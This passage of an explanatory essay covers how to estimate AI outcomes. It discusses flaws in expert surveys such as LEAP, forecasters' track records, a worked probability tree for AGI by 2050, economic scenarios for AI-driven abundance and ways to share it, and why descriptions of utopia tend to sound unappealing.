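People are especially unreliable at estimating very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Most of them probably had no number in mind and picked one that looked small on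 the scale in front of them. Grace and colleagues mention a similar result for AI risk, though they think AI researchers' training with numbers may make them somewhat less susceptible.

Small probabilities also make it hard to combine opinions, because different ways of averaging can give very different figures for the consensus. The two groups' final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their simple average is about 10%, while their geometric mean, which high values affect less, is about 1.5%.

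Vaguely defined outcomes cause a different problem. People asked about an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome have to decide whether a permanent dictatorship counts. The 2023 experiment defined existential catastrophe much more clearly, but its definition excluded a world tyranny with eight billion subjects and a working economy, so the sceptics' 0.12% can't be used as an estimate of bad lock-in.

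Even carefully worded questions can produce inconsistent estimates. Grace and colleagues gave different researchers different versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for disasters from AI advances in general, but 10% for those resulting from people's inability to control AI, which are a subset and so can't be more likely. As in Tversky and Kahneman's result with the invasion of Poland, naming a cause made the disaster seem more probable.

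Answers about timing were just as sensitive. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together.

### The panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first round, in 2025, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The original launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

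The panel was asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events. It wasn't asked how likely each scenario was. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works out how far apart the numbers can be. The following example adapts that arithmetic. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Conversely, if she had the same opinion of the panel but answered 23%, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

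Her best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the square of her error, as LEAP did, she should give the average, 36%. If they penalise the absolute size of the error, she should give 20%, because that is the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and probably many others did the same, so nobody can now tell what the panel believed.

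The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording within a few weeks. It chose the strange design because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepts this reason and suggests asking for both the direct probability and a forecast of the panel's vote. That seems right, since the direct probability shows what people believe and the vote forecast can test how well they predict.

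Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious and that people who expected less had no way to say so. AI has already gone beyond that scenario in one respect. In the slow scenario, AI systems rarely find new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, but they were settling major open problems in mathematics by 2026. Still, the lack of a stagnation option may well influence the answers.

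### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but people can check the same forecasters' shorter-term predictions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The forecasters were nearly exact on some tests of capability. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, they expected a best score of 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%.

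They did worse on questions closer to society. Besides underestimating the AI companies' revenue, they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from its models to "high", which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

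Three-quarters of these forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their good benchmark forecasts don't support that estimate, because the benchmarks didn't test it.

Over a longer period, most people have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

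Other records agree with him about the direction of the error:

- In an earlier tournament in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.
- LEAP's median expert expected a best score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges, though the benchmark's questions change over time.
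- In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, fell to a proof made with AI in November 2026.

This record is a good reason to expect faster progress than the panels do, which raises the estimated risk of disaster. LEAP's conditional estimates of that risk by 2100 are 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress. Ignoring everything in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If they gave rapid progress a 60% chance, the risk would be 6.8%.

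But the record doesn't show whether 10% is the right figure for a world of rapid progress. Two people could predict every benchmark score perfectly while one expects eutopia and the other extinction, because they disagree about what capable AI will do to people. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores from existing trends and learn from their mistakes within a year, but they have no such trend for how humanity fares alongside AI that outperforms it.

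LEAP's forecasts suggest that more capable AI may not make people much more satisfied with their lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress would raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow. It would also cut annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000. Yet people around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and most of the panel's medians for 2040 are only about 5.5 to 5.6, regardless of how fast AI progresses. These forecasts could be wrong, especially because they rely on a trend from before advanced AI. But anyone who defines eutopia as a world where people are much more satisfied with their lives can't assume that better AI, or even better health, will produce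 it.

AI systems now make forecasts too, and one won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats it as an open problem whether this skill extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Estimating AI outcomes mostly involves answering conditional questions.

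### Building a probability tree

A probability tree breaks one very hard question into several slightly easier ones. The procedure is:

1. Settle the date, whose lives count and what "good" and "very bad" mean.
2. Choose a few events that would separate the outcomes, and put them in order.
3. Estimate the chance of each event given everything before it. Use surveys where they exist, and try expressing each number both as a percentage and as "1 in X".
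4. Multiply along each path, and check that the endings add up to 100%.
5. Change one number at a time, over the range that well-informed people might defend.

An invented forecaster, Ben, wants to know how AGI arriving by 2050 might turn out for humans. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. AGI here means AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These forecasts suggest very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Ben thinks the panel has underestimated the pace of progress, so he says 60%.

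If AGI arrives, he gives people an 80% chance of keeping control of it. This is close to the view of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, who on average put the chance of an extreme disaster from losing control at 19%. If people keep control, he gives a 70% chance that power stays spread among many people and institutions. For this estimate, he looks at LEAP's median expert, who gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. He knows of no useful survey on the last step, that most people share in the gains, and guesses 50%.

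| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2050 | 1 − 0.6 | 40% |
| AGI, but people lose control | 0.6 × 0.2 | 12% |
| Control kept, but a few people hold the power | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 14.4% |
| Power spread, but gains not shared | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 16.8% |
| Power spread and gains shared | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 16.8% |

Ben counts only the last ending as good, so his probability of a good outcome is about 17%. He counts loss of control and concentrated power as very bad, with a combined probability of about 26%. The other two endings are ordinary or mixed.

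Now he changes one input at a time. He uses a very wide range for control, because informed people disagree about it so much.

| Input | Ben's estimate | Range | Chance of good | Chance of very bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 60% | 40% to 80% | 11% to 22% | 18% to 35% |
| Control kept | 80% | 20% to 99% | 4% to 21% | 52% to 18% |
| Power spread | 70% | 50% to 85% | 12% to 20% | 36% to 19% |
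| Gains shared | 50% | 30% to 70% | 10% to 24% | 26% throughout |

Varying the estimate for control across its range changes both answers most, so Ben should spend most of his time on the arguments about alignment. The effect is large partly because that range is so wide. If he instead raised each estimate in turn by ten percentage points, sharing the gains would increase the probability of the good outcome most, from 17% to 20%, while control would increase it only to 19%. The estimates are multiplied together, so equal increases matter most for the smallest one. Sharing the gains doesn't affect the probability of the very bad outcomes, because it enters the tree only after they have been avoided.

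A change in one input may also change another. Suppose governments make AI safer by allowing only two companies to build it. This raises the chance of keeping control from 80% to 90%, but lowers the chance that power stays widely spread from 70% to 55%. The probability of the good outcome falls to 15%, and that of the very bad ones rises to 30%. Changing only the control branch would have made the policy look like an improvement.

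The tree also depends on Ben's assumption that no future without AGI would be good enough to count. If a tenth of them were, his estimated chance of a good outcome would rise from 17% to about 21%. If he kept that assumption but also required people to be much more satisfied with their lives, and gave that a 50% chance once the gains were shared, the estimate would fall from 17% to about 8%.

A well-structured estimate can also be wrong because of a bad input. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with how fast available computing power was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of her disputed assumptions held up very well, yet her date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Ben's tree has only four inputs, and he guessed one of them. He would do better to report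 his chance of a good outcome as "somewhere between 5% and 25%, depending mostly on control" than as 16.8%.

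## Describing abundance: what becomes cheap, what stays scarce and who gets it

Most promises of abundance are too vague to test. "AI will make everybody rich", for example, doesn't specify when, which goods people will have or what counts as rich. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes made a testable promise, which turned out to be half right.

### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires average growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. With a few years to go, income per person has risen about fivefold in Britain and sixfold or more in the United States. He also expected people to work about 15 hours a week, but full-time workers in both countries work closer to 40.

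If an hour's work buys six times as much as in 1930, a person who worked 48 hours a week then could match that living standard today by working eight, and nearly double it by working 15. Most people have chosen higher incomes over a week that short.

There are several plausible reasons. People wanted things that nobody in 1930 could have wanted, such as antibiotics and cheap flights. Many people's incomes rose more slowly than the average. Some of the extra leisure came as longer schooling, holidays and retirement, which mostly doesn't show up in weekly working hours. Keynes himself noticed another reason. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from needs they feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others, and he admitted that the second kind might have no limit.

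He could forecast income from a growth rate alone, but to forecast working hours he needed a theory of what rich people would want. Anyone describing abundance after AI has to make both kinds of forecast and should keep them separate.

### *Machines of Loving Grace*

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is more ambitious than Keynes's but also more careful about its limits. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct experiments through a computer, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. The essay describes the five to ten years after such AI first exists, in five areas beginning with biology and health.

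Amodei's central claim is that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a speed-up of between five times (50 years in ten) and 20 times (100 years in five). That is well below what millions of tireless geniuses might suggest, because he thinks other things would hold them back. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he points out that an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Likewise, a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence.

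*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five limits:

- Experiments take real time. Cells divide no faster because a clever machine is watching.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex to predict well.
- People may refuse a change, or the law may require their involvement.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws.

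Narayanan's point about coding also applies to medicine. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test in people, discovering it ten times faster only cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. But AI might also find ten times as many good drugs, and hospitals could test them at the same time. Patients would still wait more than eight years, but would then get ten times as many new treatments. Anyone who says medicine will go "ten times faster" should specify whether they mean that each drug will arrive sooner or that more drugs will arrive.

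A more basic objection is that extra intelligence may eventually stop being useful. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares making a mind smarter to making a ball rounder, which stops helping once the ball is round enough. He may be right about a single mind, but Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on unlimited intelligence. A million merely excellent biologists would also speed up research if they had enough laboratories.

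Amodei's definition includes proving unsolved theorems, and AI has since proved several famous ones. His biology forecast is harder to judge because people can disagree about whether AI that meets the whole definition exists yet. If the forecast period is counted from the end of 2026, it ends between 2031 and 2036. A drug that AI designed when the essay came out would normally still be in trials.

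Economists at his own company expect little from faster research in the short run. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. Even in its extreme scenario, faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by then, because research still has to wait for physical tasks. The economists call this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

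### How goods could become cheap

If AI can automate both production and research, each can speed up the other. More output pays for more computers, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. In some economic models of this loop, growth keeps accelerating. But in the model used by Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort eventually makes the economy larger without permanently raising its growth rate.

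Robots matter because ideas also have to be turned into physical goods. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes robots that manufacture more robots, with each unit lowering the cost of the next. A factory owner who wants to expand today has to find workers as well as machines, but if machines can do all the work, she needs only machines, materials and energy.

The growth rate of such an economy equals the share of output that people reinvest, times the yearly output from each dollar of machinery, minus the share of machinery that wears out each year. Suppose people reinvest 60% of output and 5% of the machinery wears out each year. If a dollar of machinery produces 33 cents of output a year, which is roughly the ratio in rich countries today, the economy grows by 15% a year. To grow by 85%, each dollar of machinery would have to produce $1.50 a year, which means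 a machine would produce its own value in eight months. Optimists and sceptics can therefore argue about something they can measure, which is how long a robot takes to produce output worth as much as another robot.

Elon Musk has predicted a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each producing five times as much as a person, according to NDTV Profit's *AI + Robots Equals To Over 100% Growth In Global Economy* (2026). They would do the work of five billion people, more than the world's present workforce. For comparison, the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's stock at about two million industrial robots, and China installs 54% of the world's new ones each year. Going from two million to a billion in a decade would take nine doublings, or one every 13 months. Starting from two million understates the growth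 needed, because most industrial robots are very different from humanoids.

### What stays scarce

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Mozart's day. Factory wages rise as factories become more productive, and orchestras have to match them or lose their players. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, sectors that don't automate take a growing share of spending.

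The effect can hold back a whole economy. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 50 make goods and 50 look after people, and everyone wants goods and care in equal amounts. If AI makes the goods workers ten times as productive, about nine of them can make all the goods people want, and the other 91 people work in care. Living standards rise by only 82%, and care goes from half of all spending to about nine-tenths. Even if making goods needed no workers, living standards could only double, because the number of carers could only rise from 50 to 100.

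The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) applies a similar argument to Britain and the United States. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of both economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. Even this may be too high, because it assumes that customers want twice as much law and banking. If they want the old mix of goods and services, the gain is about 11%. The article adds that AI may keep people with chronic diseases alive longer while progress on dementia lags, which would push even more workers into care.

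But the argument depends on AI doing little for care, construction and hotels. Capable robots would remove much of the limit, leaving only the work that people want a human to do. A robot could probably carry a coffin well, for example, but many families would still want people to do it. Korinek, in slides for the Bank of England, gives human connection, sport, art and religion as examples.

Energy could be a tighter limit. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power. If output rose 200-fold and energy use rose with it, the world would need about 4,000 terawatts. Supplying that from solar panels alone would mean covering between a third and three-quarters of the planet's land, depending on how much energy the switch to electricity saved. Unless industry moves into space, a 200-fold increase in output would therefore have to come mostly from using energy far more efficiently or from producing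 things that take little energy to make.

Land prices limit how far cheaper construction can improve affordability. A $500,000 house might consist of a $200,000 building on a $300,000 plot. If robots cut the cost of the building by 90%, to $20,000, while incomes double and buyers bid twice as much for the plot, the house would cost $620,000. Relative to income, it would be 38% cheaper, which is a real improvement but far less than 90%. Better transport would help more, because it increases the number of plots within reach of a city.

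More output can't make positional goods abundant. If everybody's income rises 200-fold, a family that could outbid 60% of its neighbours for a place at the best school can still outbid only 60% of them. The desire for such goods is Keynes's second kind of need, the need to be ahead of other people, and it may be one reason people kept working.

### How fast the economy might grow

The Chicago Fed, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The median member of every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, above the typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

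Forecasters were then asked to assume rapid progress by 2030, much as in LEAP's rapid scenario, with robots that can help in any home or factory. Experts expected growth of around 4%, and economists 3.5%. These figures look low for a world with such machines, but forecasters were told that the scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and that law and custom could delay adoption.

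People disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Their different views about how fast AI will progress explain surprisingly little of the disagreement.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula for productivity growth, but Acemoglu gets about 0.07 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel get 0.5 to 1.3 because their assumptions differ.

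In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but still think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. People at AI companies often expect much more. Amodei has mentioned 10–15%, and his colleague Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Korinek and colleagues reach 15% by 2030 only in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. They don't estimate how likely this scenario is.

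*AI 2040* goes much further. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, give its growth rate as about 85% by 2032–33, with governments capping growth at one doubling a year. A footnote to the scenario, which a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, has world output growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. The average person's real wealth grows by about as much. (The footnote actually reads "200x orders of magnitude", which would be a one followed by 200 zeros. The reader pointed out the slip.)

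| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, all groups | 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 times |
| Karger and colleagues, experts, rapid AI progress | 4% | 18 years | 1.5 times |
| Moll and Imas, top of baseline | 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
| *AI 2040* | 85% | 14 months | 470 times |

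The two figures for *AI 2040* are consistent. Growth of 85% a year from 2032 to 2039 multiplies output by 137, so the economy would have to grow by 46% in total over 2030 and 2031 for the total increase to be 200-fold. The newsletter that criticized the scenario's economics instead gave growth of 50% in 2032 and about 100% a year afterwards. If the 100% rate lasted through 2039, output would rise 192-fold.

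Consistent figures can still be wrong. The AI Futures Project recommends an agreement between America and China and predicts what its effects would be, so critics can fairly judge the growth figures as a forecast. They may never be able to test that forecast directly, because the project gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

A more practical test is a public bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year before the end of 2033, described in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20% chance. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so recovering from a recession doesn't count towards it. Growth that fast would make a baseline of 4–5% look far too low.

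Even a correct growth forecast might be a poor indicator of how well people will live. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, accepts that people are usually better off in countries with a higher GDP. But he argues that this link is weak when comparing paths that technology could take, and that we should often hope for the path with slower growth. For example, a cheap pill that prevented dementia might reduce GDP by emptying care homes, while an expensive new form of entertainment might raise it.

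### Who gets the money

Optimists point out that a small share of a much larger economy can still be a good income, and this applies to wages too. If output rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, total wages still rise to about 1.7 times their previous level, while income from capital rises to 22.5 times. With that growth in output, total wages would fall only if labour's share dropped below 6%.

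Workers in this example can buy more bread but less land, because their share of the income available to bid for the best plots has fallen from 60% to 10%. The 1.7 figure is for all workers combined. If only half of them still work, those who do earn 3.3 times as much as before on average, and the rest earn nothing.

Smaller changes can eliminate the gain. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality* concludes that total wages are no higher than they would be without AI. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in all other jobs, including electricians' jobs, are 34% higher. The scenario does not include rapid progress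 in robotics, which would threaten these jobs too.

Economists disagree about what happens after that. Korinek and colleagues note that in standard models people keep building machines until the extra profit disappears, and all the gains end up in wages. In Pascual Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and nobody pays a person more than it would cost to have computers do the same job. If $3,000 of computing can replace a year of bookkeeping, a bookkeeper can't earn much more than $3,000 a year. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages need not.

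The disagreement is largely about whether there will still be important work that only people can do. If there is, Baumol's effect slows growth but keeps human carers and musicians well paid. If there isn't, growth can be much faster, and most people will need an income from a source other than work. Anyone who promises both explosive growth and high wages for all should explain where those wages would come from.

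### Ways to share it

The best-known remedy is a basic income, an equal payment to everybody. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or roughly a tenth of what the economy would produce in 2030 without AI. That share would fall to about 6% if output were 1.5 times as large, and to about 1% if it were ten times as large. Whether a generous basic income is affordable therefore depends heavily on which growth forecast is right.

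A negative income tax costs less while most people still have jobs, because it pays less to those who earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and payments stop at $24,000. As jobs disappear, more people qualify for the full amount, and the scheme gradually turns into a basic income without a new law.

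Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, would give everyone a share in the ownership of AI instead. Income from the shares would rise with AI profits, whereas a legislature has to vote to raise a benefit. A government that buys shares after investors have priced in the boom pays for the future profits in advance, so it needs to buy early, collect taxes from the companies in shares, or take the shares by law. It also has to decide whether people may sell their shares. Some people will soon have nothing left if sales are allowed, but a ban would deny everyone one of the usual rights of ownership.

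OpenAI has proposed a collective version, a public wealth fund that would own stakes in AI companies and pay citizens from the returns. The fund would be modeled on Norway's oil fund and Alaska's Permanent Fund, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI proposes AI driven economic change including robot taxes, public wealth funds* (2026). The company also suggests taxing automation and moving to a 32-hour week without a pay cut, though that is more than twice as long as the week Keynes expected.

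Permit fees fund the citizen's dividend in *AI 2040*. Governments limit the number of computers and robots, companies pay for permission to use them, and most of the fees go to citizens. It is sensible to tax the scarcest thing in the economy, but the revenue depends on governments continuing to enforce the limit.

Published figures for this dividend differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) has it rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for sharply falling prices. The investment platform Webull reports $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. At $1.6 million each, 270 million adults would receive $432 trillion, about 13 times what the American economy would produce in 2030 without AI. But with growth of 50% in 2032 and 85% a year after that, output in 2035 would be less than ten times its 2031 level, so the payments would probably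 exceed the output that funds them. The most likely explanation is that the dividend and the growth rate use different price adjustments. A dividend of $1 million would be possible at those growth rates, though it would take most of the country's output.

The dividend also shows how an average can mislead. Webull reports that adults outside America and China would get an average of $1,200 a year from the American government. That is more than the average income in the poorest countries and could transform many lives, but the first American dividend is 37 times as large.

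Economists currently prefer narrower measures. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining for workers, 37.4% a basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee, while the public supported both targeted and broad measures. The economists' answers fit their forecasts, since retraining makes sense if most jobs survive. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties the response to the scale of job losses. With unemployment at 10%, Anthropic would support expanding unemployment insurance. If losses reached unprecedented levels, it would consider a basic income, public wealth funds and shared ownership, though it says it is less certain about these.

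Google DeepMind launched its own institute for such questions in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. In one of the institute's essays, *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), Jacobs and Imas review eleven policies, asking whether each gives people agency and democratic power, protects their welfare, is feasible, and would last across different economic futures.

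No remedy does best on all of these tests. A basic income protects people's welfare well, but it gives them little power if they depend on a government that no longer needs them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Voting shares would give them more power, but they would lose income if a company failed. Retraining is the easiest to introduce, but it would be the first to become useless if AI did nearly all the work. A combination therefore seems better than any one remedy. The government could top up low incomes now, while a public fund buys shares before anyone knows how valuable they will be.

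Others have also looked for policies that don't depend on a single forecast. A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures and recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who studied how AI could affect American public debt, put a high value on policies that work in several scenarios.

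### Questions for any claim of abundance

Suppose a company announces that AI will make housing almost free by 2035. Seven questions would turn this into something that people can check.

1. What exactly becomes cheap, and by how much? Hours of work are a better measure than dollars, because prices and pay both change. The company might say that the monthly rent on a two-bedroom flat will fall from 60 hours of median pay to 6.
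2. Where, and for whom? Flats in an empty desert are a different promise from flats within 45 minutes of central London. If most people no longer have jobs, the measure should be their total income, including benefits.
3. What does it need besides intelligence? Housing needs land, planning permission, electricity and materials, and the company should say which of these runs short first.
4. What will people compete for instead? If construction costs nothing, buyers may spend the savings on outbidding each other for the same streets.
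5. Do the totals add up? The number of flats times the land and energy for each one can't exceed what is available, just as a dividend times the number of citizens can't exceed output.
6. Who could take it away? A tenant whose rent is low because of a yearly government grant is less secure than one who owns the flat.
7. What should happen within two years if the claim is true? Robots should be finishing ordinary houses for noticeably less than human crews charge. If building costs are still rising by the end of 2028, the company should have to explain why 2035 is still realistic.

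## Describing a future that people would want to live in

A promise of abundance can pass all seven of those tests and still not appeal to people. Writers have described ideal societies since Plato, but few readers have wanted to live in one. The problem may be the societies themselves or how people write about them. If it is the writing, a future could be much better than it sounds.

### Why ideal societies sound unpleasant

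George Orwell published *Can Socialists Be Happy?* in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* in 1943, under the name John Freeman. He observed that the Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seem to enjoy themselves, while the inhabitants of utopias never do. H. G. Wells had imagined a world without war, disease, dirt or overwork. Orwell agreed that everyone wants to be rid of those things, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in Wells's "garden suburb infested by naked schoolmarms."

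Orwell thought people can imagine happiness only as relief. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are happy because for once they have enough to eat. Medieval songs celebrated spring because it brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. A man with a toothache thinks happiness means not having one, and Orwell believed nearly all utopian writers made the same mistake by taking something that was pleasant because it was temporary and making it last forever.

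Contrast with recent misery explains why a description of happiness is convincing better than it explains why people are happy. People in rich countries tend to be more satisfied than people in poor ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if happiness depended on recent misery. But readers who have never had a problem won't feel relief that it is gone, so a writer has to show them how it hurt people.

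Orwell concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood, treat happiness as a by-product, and not try to foresee the details. That advice is sensible when later generations can correct early mistakes, but less useful if some decisions about AI turn out to be very hard to reverse, because people then need a fairly clear idea of the future they are aiming for.

Holden Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* lists three common faults in descriptions of utopia: dullness, sameness and strangeness. Utopias seem uniform because a description has room for only a few ways of life, so readers assume that everyone has to live like that. They seem strange because people value many things about their present lives that they could hardly name, so a very different world always seems to be missing something.

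Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its characters work about four hours a day, choose a new workplace whenever they like, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Each of these sounds like an improvement for most people, yet Karnofsky pictured fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. The community's communal child-rearing and its taboo on thanking anyone reminded him of *Brave New World*, which Aldous Huxley wrote as a dystopia.

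Karnofsky also tested descriptions of utopia, some from books and some of his own, on several hundred people in online surveys. Every description averaged below 4 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated one described a world where people can do whatever they want unless they interfere with someone else's life, and where everyone can afford whatever they want and feels fulfilled. One built around government scored very low, although most respondents were on the political left.

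The winning description had an unfair advantage because it stated outright that everyone was happy. But a version that didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment still came third, so the freedom itself seems to have appealed to people.

Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. In Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia*, "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial or gender discrimination all scored at least 4.5. This may be partly because each added feature is another chance to put readers off, just as each added step makes a scenario less likely. If each feature of a utopia puts off one reader in ten, and the dislikes are unrelated, a description with ten features would suit only 35% of readers.

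A writer who describes a utopia in more detail makes it easier to picture, but also gives more people a reason to reject it.

### When one design has to suit everyone

Sameness is a more serious fault in a utopia that somebody tries to build. Étienne Cabet, a French socialist, described a strictly regimented communist society in his novel *Voyage to Icaria* and founded a real Icaria in Illinois in 1849. According to Infobae's *La historia de las utopías en la ficción* (2026), an article on Joad Raymond Wren's book *The Uses of Utopia*, within a few years the residents were collecting possessions, hunting, fishing, smoking and drinking, and the women wore make-up and jewellery. Cabet made the rules stricter instead of concluding that he had misjudged what people enjoy, and he demanded that his term as president be four years rather than one.

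The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that any single design for utopia is coercive because some people won't freely accept its values. He imagined cavemen working out together the best possible society for all time, and asked whether the reasons we smile at them also apply to us.

Monika Bielskyte, a futurist who developed the Protopia Futures framework, told Salon (2023) that marginalised people are almost always missing from utopias. They often do better in dystopias, which at least include them. A writer can check for this omission by asking where a deaf child or a convicted thief would live in the world described.

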